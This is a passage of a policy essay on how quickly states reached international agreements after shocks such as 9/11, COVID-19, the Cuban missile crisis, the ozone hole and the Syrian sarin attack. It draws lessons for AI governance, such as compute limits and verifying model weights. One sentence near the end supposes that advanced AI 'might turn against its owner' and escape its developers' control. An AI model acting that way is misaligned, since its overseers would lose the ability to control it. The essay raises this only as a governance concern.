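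The asset freezes also harmed people who had no procedure for challenging them, either at home or at the UN. Governments came under pressure to freeze the assets of anyone on the Council's watch lists, and often of people on other countries' lists, without seeing the evidence. The United States alone froze the assets of more than ten thousand people and groups.

Resolution 1373 mentions human rights only once, in a clause about refugees. The Counter-Terrorism Committee at first considered human rights outside its task and for some years resisted hiring experts on them, according to Hinojosa-Martínez. The Council began reminding states of their human rights duties in January 2003, and the committee gave its staff guidance on those duties in May 2006. By then most governments had reported on their new laws.

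Governments could also now accuse one another of violating the resolution. In September 2002 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, wrote to the Council that Georgia was in "glaring violation" of Resolution 1373 for letting Chechen fighters use its territory. He reserved Russia's right to act in self-defence.

More time would not necessarily have produced a better definition, because states still have no general definition of terrorism in international law. If the sponsors had insisted on one, there might have been no resolution. They could have made the order narrower instead. Four months later, in Resolution 1390, the Council directed sanctions at Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda, which left governments much less room to choose their own targets. A hurried order on AI could do similar damage if it told states to suppress "dangerous AI" and let each decide what that meant. A numerical limit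 on the computing power used to train a model would be harder to abuse, but experts would need to work it out before the crisis.

### A shared enemy that was not a state

The Council could act quickly only if nine members voted yes and no permanent member used its veto. In 2001 every permanent member had its own reasons to vote yes. The United States had just been attacked, Russia was fighting Chechen separatists, and China wanted action against Uighur militants. No Council member supported al-Qaeda, and the resolution did not require any permanent member to give up something it valued.

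Resolution 1540 avoided that problem too. It deals with weapons held by people "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", so it does not restrict the permanent members' own arsenals. Pakistan's ambassador pointed out that the Council could not enforce disarmament on its five permanent members, since they had nuclear weapons and the veto.

The Council did much worse when its permanent members were rivals. Wang discusses two draft resolutions on weapons in outer space that failed in 2024. Russia vetoed one from the United States and Japan, and its own draft then received seven votes, two fewer than it needed. Resolution 2118 did bind Syria over its chemical weapons, but the United States and Russia had already agreed on the terms.

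The Council could probably act within days against a criminal group that had stolen a dangerous AI model, and Resolution 1373 would be a natural starting point for the text. Limits on American or Chinese AI companies would be much harder to agree on, because both governments rely on those companies for economic and military strength. But if the two governments had already agreed on limits, the Council could extend them to every other country in one evening.

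## Fast money and late law: COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, declared the new coronavirus an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Within three months, the largest economies had let poor countries postpone debt payments, and governments, charities and health agencies had set up a joint programme to develop and share vaccines. But states adopted a treaty on preventing and handling future pandemics only in May 2025, and as of December 2026 no country can sign it yet.

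| Measure | Agreed | Time since the declaration | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 suspension of poor countries' debt payments | 15 April 2020 | 11 weeks | Took effect on 1 May 2020 |
| Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator | 24 April 2020 | 12 weeks | First vaccines shipped in February 2021 |
| Security Council Resolution 2532 | 1 July 2020 | 5 months | Little effect on the wars it addressed |
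| World Trade Organization decision on vaccine patents | 17 June 2022 | 2 years 4 months | Usable at once, after the worst shortages |
| Amended International Health Regulations | 1 June 2024 | 4 years 4 months | Entered into force on 19 September 2025 |
| Pandemic Agreement | 20 May 2025 | Nearly 5 years 4 months | Not yet open for signature |

Many governments did not treat the January declaration as their own emergency. The debt decision took only five weeks when counted from 11 March, the day the WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic.

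### Money within three months

The G20, a forum of large economies, cannot make binding law. Its finance ministers already met regularly, and in April 2020 they agreed that 73 poor countries could suspend payments on debts to other governments. Each lender then rescheduled its own loans, so no parliament had to ratify a treaty. The lenders also gave up little, because the borrowers still had to pay later. Over twenty months, 48 countries postponed about $13 billion in payments. The G20 asked private lenders to do the same, but it could not compel them, and almost none did.

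The Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator was just as easy to start. The WHO, the European Commission, France and the Gates Foundation launched it within weeks, working with organisations that already had staff and donors, such as Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries. COVAX, its vaccine arm, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half that number. No government had a legal duty to leave doses for it. Rich governments had placed their own orders with manufacturers, and India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, held back exports during its own wave of infections. Emanuel (2024) reported for the American broadcaster NPR on an estimate that this unequal access cost more than a million lives, since some richer countries were giving boosters while dozens of poorer ones had hardly any doses.

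Existing institutions with money did not always act quickly. In the spring of 2020 the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) wanted the fund to create a large amount of its reserve asset, which members can exchange for hard currency. The Trump administration was opposed, and the United States holds about 16.5 percent of the votes, enough to block a decision that needs 85 percent. The IMF issued $650 billion of the asset in August 2021, after a new American president had taken office and almost nineteen months after the WHO's declaration.

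### Five months to ask for a ceasefire

On 23 March 2020 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appealed for a worldwide ceasefire so that health workers could reach people in war zones. Some armed groups responded. The National Liberation Army, a Colombian guerrilla group, stopped its attacks for April and then resumed them. The Security Council did not support the appeal until July, when it used Resolution 2532 to demand a halt to the conflicts on its agenda and call for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days.

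Council members had few objections to the ceasefire itself, but they disagreed about whether the text should mention the WHO. China wanted it to, but the United States, which had suspended its payments to the WHO in April and accused it of shielding China, refused. In May, the United States also rejected a compromise that referred only to specialised health agencies. The final text avoided the issue by citing an earlier General Assembly resolution that mentioned the WHO.

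The disputed origin of the virus made this quarrel worse. American officials suggested that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army had brought it there. In 2020 both governments could therefore read even a polite reference to the WHO as taking a side on who was to blame. An international team organised by the WHO did not visit Wuhan until January 2021, and China rejected the WHO's plan for a second study that July. The origin is still disputed, whereas nobody doubted which reactor had exploded at Chernobyl.

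The Council had moved much faster on Ebola in 2014. Six weeks after the WHO declared the West African epidemic an emergency, the Council unanimously passed Resolution 2177, which called the epidemic a threat to international peace and urged states to send help. The United States drafted it, and China voted for it. Neither resolution asked much of the permanent members, so the rivalry between the two governments probably explains most of the difference in speed.

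### Twenty months on patents

In October 2020, before any country had approved a fully tested vaccine, India and South Africa proposed that the World Trade Organization (WTO) let its members ignore many intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products until most of the world's people were immune. The WTO normally decides by consensus, so a few opponents could hold up the proposal.

The European Union, Britain, Switzerland and at first the United States objected. They argued that factories lacked materials and expertise rather than permission, and that companies would invest less in vaccines for the next pandemic if governments suspended their rights in this one. Supporters answered that without a waiver, patent holders would decide who could manufacture and where. The United States changed its position in May 2021 and supported a waiver for vaccines, but members took another thirteen months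 to agree.

The June 2022 decision was much narrower than the proposal. For five years, it let developing countries authorise production of COVID-19 vaccines without the patent holder's consent. It did not oblige companies to reveal trade secrets, which a factory may need in order to copy a complicated vaccine. Members gave themselves six months to decide whether to include tests and treatments, but never agreed to. The main shortage of vaccines was already over by June 2022.

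The proposal would have imposed costs on companies in a few countries, mostly to benefit people in other countries, and those few countries could withhold consent. Fading attention cannot explain the delay, because the negotiators were arguing during some of the deadliest months of the pandemic.

### Health rules that bind states unless they object

The WHO declared an emergency in 2020 under powers that states had given it after the epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which began in southern China in late 2002 and killed nearly 800 people. At the time, the International Health Regulations, the WHO's binding rules on the spread of disease, required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China therefore had no duty under them to report a new illness, and for months it disclosed very little.

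States rewrote the regulations in 2005 to cover any event that might become an international emergency. A government must now notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event might qualify, and the WHO can follow up reports from unofficial sources. States adopted the new rules 26 months after the WHO's global alert about SARS in March 2003, and the rules entered into force 25 months after that, in June 2007. The negotiators had a head start, because the WHO's members had asked for a revision in 1995. SARS was under control by July 2003, but outbreaks of bird flu kept governments worried about a pandemic during the talks.

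States do not have to ratify these regulations. According to South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, they bind every WHO member that does not reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline, so a government can consent by doing nothing. In 2022, members shortened the wait before future amendments take effect from 24 months to 12.

WHO members used the shorter procedure for the amendments prompted by COVID-19. The World Health Assembly, their yearly meeting, adopted the amendments on the last day of its 2024 session, after the talks had nearly collapsed. The amendments create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and aim to improve information sharing. Members received formal notice on 19 September 2024, according to Bahrain's Ministry of Health in *International Health Regulations (2005)*, and the amendments entered into force exactly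 a year later. The regulations have 196 parties, according to the WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025), so most of the world took on the new duties at the same time.

The procedure did not help negotiators agree any sooner, and it could not bind a government determined to stay out. The United States formally rejected the amendments in July 2025, and South Centre notes that a few other countries did the same. An AI agreement could use the same opt-out rule to avoid waiting for ratifications, but a government with a leading AI industry would be among the least likely to miss the deadline for objecting.

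### The treaty that no country can sign

States began negotiating the Pandemic Agreement in December 2021, 22 months after the emergency declaration. They missed their first deadline, in May 2024. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, they settled the text on 16 April 2025, after 13 formal rounds. A committee of the World Health Assembly approved the agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day (UN Geneva, 2025).

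States reached agreement partly by postponing the hardest question. Moon (2026) describes the intended bargain in *The Pandemic Agreement's Unfinished Chapter*. A country with an outbreak would quickly share samples of the pathogen and its genetic sequence. In return, it would get a share of the resulting benefits, such as vaccines, technology and royalties. The treaty contains only the basic terms and leaves the rest to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". The treaty cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts that annex.

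Think Global Health's *The Pandemic Agreement Fractures in the Latest Negotiations* reported after the September 2024 round that states might leave critical issues until after adoption. They did, and gave themselves a year to finish the annex. Chatham House's *The Pandemic Agreement may weaken, rather than strengthen multilateralism* (2025) warned that many people expected the annex to take substantially longer, which it did.

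Governments disagree mainly about who must share which benefits, and when. Developing countries want manufacturers to sign a binding contract before they receive any samples or data. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*, blame much of the delay on rich countries' reluctance to accept this, though they write for the Third World Network, a group that campaigns for the developing countries' position. African governments have proposed that countries or regions keep the samples and data, and that manufacturers agree terms with both the WHO and the country or region before using them. At the talks in November 2026, Algeria, speaking for the African group, said nobody would trust a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience", according to Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*.

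There are serious objections to putting new conditions on the sharing of samples and data. Scientists used to share both fairly openly, and the conditions could slow them down in the first days of an outbreak. Manufacturers might also find the sequence elsewhere and avoid the contract. Pakistan's delegate replied that finding data somewhere is not the same as having lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries "will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back."

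An earlier dispute over influenza suggests that this sort of bargain can take years. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO's laboratories around the start of 2007 because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO members agreed on a sharing system in May 2011, more than four years later, and it covered only influenza viruses that might cause a pandemic. The new annex is meant to cover many more kinds of pathogen.

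In May 2026 the Assembly extended the talks and asked for a result by May 2027, or earlier if members called a special session (WHO, *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly*, 2026). After two more weeks of negotiation that November, governments again promised to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The agreement needs sixty ratifications to enter into force, and states cannot ratify it yet. Even if the Assembly adopts the annex on time, countries will not be able to sign until more than seven years after the emergency declaration.

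The United States is unlikely to be among them. In January 2025 it gave a year's notice that it would leave the WHO, and in January 2026 it announced that it had left. The other governments settled the treaty's text without it. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 153 to 3 for a non-binding declaration welcoming the agreement. The United States, Argentina and Israel voted against it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026).

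Moon reports that the American government has also made its own agreements with 24 countries in Africa and Latin America, which will share samples and data with it in return for an estimated $20 billion in health funding over five years. If companies and other governments can get the data from the United States, they will have less reason to accept the annex's obligations. These deals show that states can still agree on sharing when the payment is definite and only two governments have to settle the terms, but they may also make the global system harder to complete.

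### What the long talks cost

The WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023, while the treaty was still being negotiated. Since then governments have had less reason to hurry. CIVICUS Lens' *Pandemic Agreement* describes global health as a lower political priority than before and reports a 21 percent cut to the WHO's proposed budget for 2026 and 2027. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that, after the September 2026 negotiating round, a few delegations said members had agreed there was "no reason for Parties to rush", given the stakes.

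The long talks also gave opponents time to organise. Emanuel describes false claims that the treaty would let the WHO impose lockdowns and compulsory vaccination. According to Think Global Health, all 49 Republican senators signed a letter asking President Joe Biden to withdraw support for both the treaty and the amended regulations. The senators said they would regard both as treaties that needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Biden's government took part in the talks for three years, but the text was not ready before he left office, and his successor withdrew from the talks. If the text had been ready earlier, the United States might have signed it, though the senators would still have opposed it.

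Rivalry between the United States and China explains less of this delay than of the Security Council's. The dispute over the annex is mostly between developing countries and richer ones, and it continued after the United States left the treaty talks. The unequal distribution of vaccines in 2021 probably matters more. Governments that relied on voluntary sharing and received few doses now want firm guarantees before they give anything up, and manufacturers' home countries want to offer those guarantees least of all.

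The negotiators may have good reason not to hurry. Moon argues that a weak deal would be harder to get through parliaments, so the treaty might fail later even if they finished the annex sooner. But if another pandemic begins before they finish, the world will not have the treaty's protection.

### Does the pandemic show that states cannot act fast?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) calls the global response to COVID-19 "disjointed" and treats it as a cautionary tale for a future AI crisis. That description fits how governments shared vaccines and negotiated the pandemic treaty, but it fits the first three months less well. In that time, governments agreed on debt relief and a global vaccine programme faster than they had adopted the conventions after Chernobyl, although these early measures imposed no new legal duties.

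The response to Ebola followed a similar pattern. Guinea reported the outbreak in March 2014, and the WHO drew heavy criticism for waiting until August to declare an emergency. But the UN set up its first emergency health mission the day after the Security Council passed Resolution 2177, and WHO members later created an emergency fund and a permanent health emergencies programme. Although more than 11,000 people died, states did not write a new treaty. They may not have needed one, because the 2005 regulations already required countries to report outbreaks. The main failures were the WHO's slowness and the lack of money, staff and basic health services in the affected countries.

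States were therefore slow in only some of their responses to the pandemic. They acted quickly when existing bodies could spend or coordinate and no government able to block the decision objected. Such objections delayed action on the IMF's reserves and the ceasefire resolution. States were also slow when they had to divide new duties among themselves and some expected to give up more than they gained. There are exceptions even to this, since the Council passed Resolution 1373 quickly.

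After an AI shock, governments could probably fund emergency defences and exchange technical warnings within a few months. An agreement in which most countries gave up the most powerful AI for a promised share of its benefits would probably take much longer, like the unfinished annex. Many of those countries would remember how little vaccine they received in 2021.

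## Fast agreements that made states give something up

The pandemic treaty stalled once governments had to settle who would give up what. A halt to advanced AI development would raise the same problem and make it harder to solve, because the states with the leading companies would have to stop work that already brings them money and military strength. The 1986 nuclear accident conventions required states to do little more than give warning. People who hope for stricter AI rules after a shock often point instead to the agreements that followed the Cuban missile crisis, the discovery of the ozone hole and a nerve gas attack in Syria.

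| Agreement | Shock to text | Text to effect | What states gave up | Who had to agree | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | 241 days | In force the same day, working after 71 days | Almost nothing | The United States and the Soviet Union | Proposals from both sides |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 276 days | 77 days | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | Eight years of talks and a Western offer of the same ban |
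| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 853 days | 473 days to entry into force, 654 to the first limit | Half their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, in stages | At least eleven parties with two thirds of world consumption | A framework convention and a target date |
| Resolution 2118 on Syria (2013) | 37 days | Binding at once, 269 days until the last declared chemicals left | Syria's declared chemical weapons | The United States, Russia, Syria and the Security Council | A global ban with its own inspectors |

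The counts start on 22 October 1962, when President John F. Kennedy told the public about Soviet missiles in Cuba; on 16 May 1985, when the journal *Nature* published the discovery of the ozone hole; and on 21 August 2013, the day of the attack in Syria.

### A direct line between Washington and Moscow

During the missile crisis the American and Soviet leaders came close to nuclear war while their messages took hours to arrive. Eight months later their governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, usually called the hotline.

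The United States and the Soviet Union had both proposed something like the hotline before the crisis. According to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, the United States suggested "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in April 1962, and the Soviet Union suggested improving them in July. But each proposal was part of a plan for general disarmament, which had little chance of success. In December, after the crisis, the United States offered the link as a step that the two governments could take separately from disarmament.

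The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, and it took effect that day. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* dates the start of operations to 30 August. Each government looked after the equipment on its own territory. In 1967, the United States used the line to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet movements during the Arab-Israeli war. Neither side had to give up a weapon or a military plan to get the line. Governments could probably agree on a similar line for AI emergencies just as easily, but it would not slow AI development.

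### Ten days in Moscow, after eight years

American, British and Soviet negotiators opened talks in Moscow on 15 July 1963, and on 25 July they initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty was in force by 10 October, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

The Option Space, a newsletter that covers AI governance, describes the hotline and the test ban as the first responses to the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis probably helped, because Burr and Montford (2003) write in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that it made both sides more interested in a treaty. But the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, kept rejecting a limited ban until the late spring of 1963. The history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*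 does not mention Cuba and dates the first negotiations to May 1955.

The treaty dealt with radioactive fallout, and the shock over fallout had come in 1954, when an American test at Bikini atoll was almost twice as powerful as expected and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat with its fallout. Counting from that test, the three governments took more than nine years to agree on a text.

They spent most of that time arguing about inspection. In 1956 the Soviet Union argued that nobody could hide a nuclear explosion, so a promise to stop testing would be enough. President Dwight Eisenhower replied that only the largest tests were certain to be detected. In 1958 experts from both blocs met in Geneva and designed a monitoring network with 170 to 180 posts on land and ten on ships. They also accepted that inspectors would sometimes have to visit a site, because a small underground explosion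 and an earthquake can look alike on a seismograph.

The three powers stopped testing that autumn while they negotiated. Then American scientists announced new data suggesting that underground tests were harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought, which would have meant more inspections. The Soviet delegation saw this as a diversion. The American analysis was wrong because it overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, but secrecy around the work hid the error for several years. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, which ended hopes of a deal at a summit that month. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

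By early 1963 the gap between the two sides had narrowed to a few inspections a year. The United States had once asked for twenty and eventually indicated that it could accept seven, while the Soviet Union would not go above three. They also disagreed about who would inspect and how large an area they could search. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", so he may have objected less to the number of inspections than to letting inspectors in at all.

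The Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty avoided the need for onsite inspection by leaving out underground tests. Other countries can detect explosions in the air or under water from outside, and both sides thought their existing equipment was good enough to do so. Kennedy (1963), in *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, told Americans that the treaty "requires no control posts, no onsite inspection, no international body". He conceded that very distant explosions in space might still escape notice, but said a country could test more cheaply, and legally, underground.

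The Moscow negotiators had little new to devise, because the United States and Britain had proposed a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had publicly accepted the idea on 2 July 1963. Burr and Montford attribute the better atmosphere to secret letters between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June. The chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought that Khrushchev also wanted to isolate China, which was determined to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tried to link the treaty to a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but Khrushchev did not insist, and the negotiators left the pact for later discussion.

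Ratification was quick because only the three governments that had written the treaty needed to ratify it. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, after long hearings and almost three weeks of debate.

### What the test ban left alone

The treaty did have military drawbacks. On the second day of the Moscow talks, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, called a limited ban "militarily disadvantageous" in *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963), which the State Department later published. They believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in very large bombs and that the United States could not catch up without testing in the atmosphere. Neither country would be able to test missile defences under realistic conditions.

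Four weeks later the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty. Their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* set out the safeguards they wanted: "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better detection of other countries' explosions. They had never considered the very largest weapons important, and they saw a political gain in dividing the Soviet Union from China. To win over the Senate, Kennedy promised in his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that the treaty "does not halt American nuclear progress".

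The two governments moved their programmes underground. The yearly totals in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025) show that the United States carried out 683 of its 1,030 tests after 1963, and the Soviet Union 494 of its 715. The treaty did reduce fallout, because the three original parties stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China never signed, and together they exploded more than seventy devices in the atmosphere in the following years.

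Other states could not easily close the gap either, because any amendment needed the consent of all three original parties. When a conference met in January 1991 to consider extending the ban to underground tests, the United States made clear it would block the change. States finished a separate treaty against all nuclear tests in 1996, but it is still not in force.

An AI agreement could likewise limit only what other countries can observe from outside. Very large data centres are hard to hide because they are big and use a lot of electricity, so governments might agree fairly soon to limit their construction. Research into better algorithms needs no new buildings, so it would be much harder to check. If that research is what makes AI dangerous, an agreement that leaves it out might be quick to reach but do little good.

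### An ozone deadline older than the ozone hole

The Montreal Protocol required its parties to cut their use of common industrial chemicals, and it worked. It is weaker evidence that states can respond quickly to a shock, because governments had chosen the target year for the agreement before they learned of the ozone hole.

Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. On 22 March 1985 states adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a *framework convention*, meaning one that sets out general duties such as research and cooperation and leaves firm limits to later agreements called protocols. At the same conference the United States and its allies won a resolution setting 1987 as the target for a binding protocol, despite objections from European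 industry, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay based on a book by the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick.

*Nature* published the discovery of the ozone hole eight weeks later. Formal negotiations did not begin until December 1986 and took nine months, according to *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of records from the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University.

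People disagree about how much the ozone hole mattered. The Option Space treats it as the warning shot that created public and political urgency. But Benedick (2005) told the US Senate that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Those models predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years at existing emission levels. Scientists did not prove that CFCs were responsible until March 1988, six months after the signing. Public alarm may still have made ministers more willing to act, even if the negotiators avoided relying on the hole as evidence.

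The protocol covered eight chemicals. It froze CFC consumption at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then required it to be 20% below that level from mid-1993 and 50% below from mid-1998. Developing countries got extra time. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

Companies had less to lose than these cuts suggest. The Option Space says that the American chemical company DuPont had profitable alternatives and so became a supporter of regulation. This overstates how ready the substitutes were, since industry still had to develop replacements for some uses. DuPont did not announce that it would stop making CFCs until March 1988. But companies could expect to sell the replacements, and the gradual timetable gave them years to prepare. A developer told to stop training more capable AI would have no obvious replacement to sell, although it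 could keep earning money from its existing models.

The negotiators also made the limits easy to tighten. If the parties cannot reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can change the cuts, as long as they account for at least half of total consumption. The decision binds every party and normally takes effect six months after formal notice, without new ratifications. Adding a chemical requires the slower amendment procedure. Governments used both procedures once the science became clearer. In 1990 they agreed that industrial countries would end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

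This arrangement would suit AI better than the test ban's, because experts may have to revise any limit on computing power as algorithms improve. But a state with a leading AI industry might not want to sign if others could later outvote it.

### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, an area of rebel-held suburbs near Damascus. They killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American government's count. The United States blamed the Syrian government, which denied responsibility.

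President Barack Obama announced on 31 August that he had decided to strike Syria but would first ask Congress. Britain's parliament had just voted against taking part, and Congress seemed likely to refuse as well. On 9 September the US secretary of state, John Kerry, told a reporter that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could avoid a strike by handing over all his chemical weapons. Russia, Assad's main ally, took up the idea that day, and Syria accepted it. After three days of talks in Geneva, the United States and Russia published a plan on 14 September, 24 days after the chemical attack.

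Syria applied the same day to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, a global ban in force since 1997, and promised to follow it provisionally. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, approved a timetable on 27 September. The Security Council made the timetable binding a few hours later with Resolution 2118.

The timetable was very tight. Inspectors had to start work by 1 October and visit every declared site within 30 days. Syria had to destroy its production equipment by 1 November and be rid of all its chemical weapons by the middle of 2014. The inspectors arrived on time and reached 21 of the 23 declared sites by late October, but fighting made the other two too dangerous to visit. Syria disabled the equipment on time but missed the deadlines for shipping out its chemicals, and the last of about 1,300 declared tonnes left on 23 June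 2014. A crew on an American ship neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea that summer.

Removing so much poison from a country at war in ten months was impressive, but Syria had not declared everything. OPCW experts found gaps in its declaration and traces of nerve agents that Syria could not explain. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible and found that the sarin had probably come from its original stock. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than a hundred undeclared sites might have been part of the programme.

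Resolution 2118 provided for penalties if Syria broke its promises, but the Council had to vote again to impose them. Russia used its veto in 2017 to block sanctions on Syria and end the joint investigation.

The threat of force probably explains much of the speed, although Assad may have doubted that Congress would approve a strike. Russia's influence over him also mattered. The governments that designed the plan didn't have to give up any weapons themselves, so they could demand far more of Syria than they would have accepted for themselves. They might impose similar terms on a small country with a dangerous AI project. But nobody could safely threaten the United States or China like that, and copies of a model's weights would be much easier to hide than tonnes of nerve agent.

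### Did any state give up a decisive technology?

None of these agreements made a major power give up a technology it thought decisive. The nuclear powers kept and improved their warheads, and industrial countries replaced CFCs with other chemicals. Syria comes closest, since its government saw chemical weapons as a deterrent against Israel. But it gave them up under threat and apparently kept some.

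In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American envoy Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to put atomic energy under international control. Kennedy later said that opposition to international inspection had blocked that plan and many others. The Soviet Union also had little reason to accept a plan that would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

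The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a better precedent for restraint. Under it, the leading naval powers limited their battleships, then the main measure of strength at sea, and scrapped many of them. The conference took less than three months, but no sudden shock prompted it. Leicht explains in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more naval power. Countries could also count each other's battleships without entering a shipyard.

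Leicht expects enforceable AI limits to resemble disarmament treaties, because inspectors would need access to model weights, training methods or the institutions that oversee them, which governments increasingly regard as strategic secrets. Better verification technology might reduce what inspectors have to see, but a suspicious government would still have to trust the technology.

AI could be different because it might turn against its owner. Nuclear weapons do not do that by themselves, so each side in the Cold War could believe it was safer with more of them. If a shock convinced American and Chinese leaders that they could not control their own most advanced AI systems, each side would have a reason to stop even without a promise from the other. Leaders who thought only the other side's AI was unsafe would not have that reason.

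## What makes agreement fast, and what can be prepared

A shock might frighten American and Chinese leaders into wanting to restrain their own AI companies. They would still need a text, a place to negotiate and a way to check compliance, all before the political mood changed. Governments can prepare much of this in advance, though history is only a rough guide to how much it would help.

### Why the chance to act opens and closes

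In the 1980s the political scientist John Kingdon explained why governments suddenly act on problems they have neglected for years. He interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington and concluded that three things must coincide. Officials must accept that they face a problem, often because of a disaster or an alarming statistic. Experts must already have a proposal that looks workable and affordable. And the politics must be favourable, which may depend on an election, the public mood or the strength of organised interests.

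These develop largely independently, so they coincide only for short periods, which Kingdon called policy windows. People who have promoted a proposal for years, whom he called policy entrepreneurs, then present it as the answer to the new problem. For example, after 11 September 2001 the Security Council ordered states to cut off terrorist funding, and its order borrowed from a convention that diplomats had finished in 1999.

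A window for action can close because the public loses interest, another crisis draws attention away, or the ministers who wanted to act leave office. A government may pass a weak measure and consider the matter settled. Companies that kept quiet while people were angry may start lobbying again. If nobody has a workable proposal ready, the window may close before anyone can write one.

Kingdon studied one national government, but an international agreement needs policy windows to be open in several capitals at once. If an AI accident alarmed Washington in March but Beijing only in October, after American attention had moved on, each government might make an offer when the other was not ready to accept it.

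### Five conditions and four factors

Past cases suggest that a shock is more likely to lead to an international agreement when five conditions hold: (1) an institution with technical knowledge and the trust of the main governments already exists; (2) the cause of the harm is clear; (3) the harm crosses borders, so several countries have a direct stake; (4) the key governments have political reasons to agree; and (5) they have a technical or legal response they can adopt quickly.

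Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, a London research institute, name four factors instead. One is framing, or whether people see the event as an isolated failure or as a threat to everyone. Another is authority, which means that someone can take decisions quickly and others accept their right to do so. Governments also need existing pathways, such as legal powers, forums and emergency procedures, because crises speed these up but rarely create them. Finally, the main actors' incentives must stay aligned long enough to make the reforms last.

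The lists overlap on institutions and incentives. An event is easier to frame as a common threat when its cause is clear or its harm crosses borders. The Chatham House list also includes authority, which matters because governments with a good proposal and a suitable forum can still lose weeks deciding who is in charge.

### The banks in 2008

The Chatham House paper's best example of countries coordinating quickly is the 2008 financial crisis. Trouble in American mortgage lending had been spreading since summer 2007, but the worst phase began when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008.

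| Date | Step | Time since Lehman failed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2008 | The United States approves a $700 billion rescue fund | 18 days |
| 8 October 2008 | Six central banks cut interest rates together | 23 days |
| 15 November 2008 | G20 leaders end their first summit | 2 months |
| 2 April 2009 | G20 leaders agree to create the Financial Stability Board | 6½ months |
| 21 July 2010 | The Dodd-Frank Act tightens American financial regulation | 22 months |
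| 12 September 2010 | Central bankers and regulators agree the main Basel III rules on bank capital | 2 years |
| 1 January 2013 | Basel III begins to take effect, in stages | 4 years 3 months |

None of the international steps was a treaty. Central banks could cut rates the day they decided to, because they already had the legal power, and several had been lending one another currency since the previous December. G20 finance ministers had met since 1999, so heads of government only had to take over an existing forum. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, replaced a smaller body that also dated from 1999.

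Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the speed partly to harm that hit all major economies alike. This overstates how evenly the harm was spread, since no large Canadian or Chinese bank collapsed, but trade fell sharply almost everywhere and every G20 government wanted it to recover. Wilkinson and colleagues also point out that officials understood how a failing bank could bring down others, and that emergency powers let a few people act without the usual approvals.

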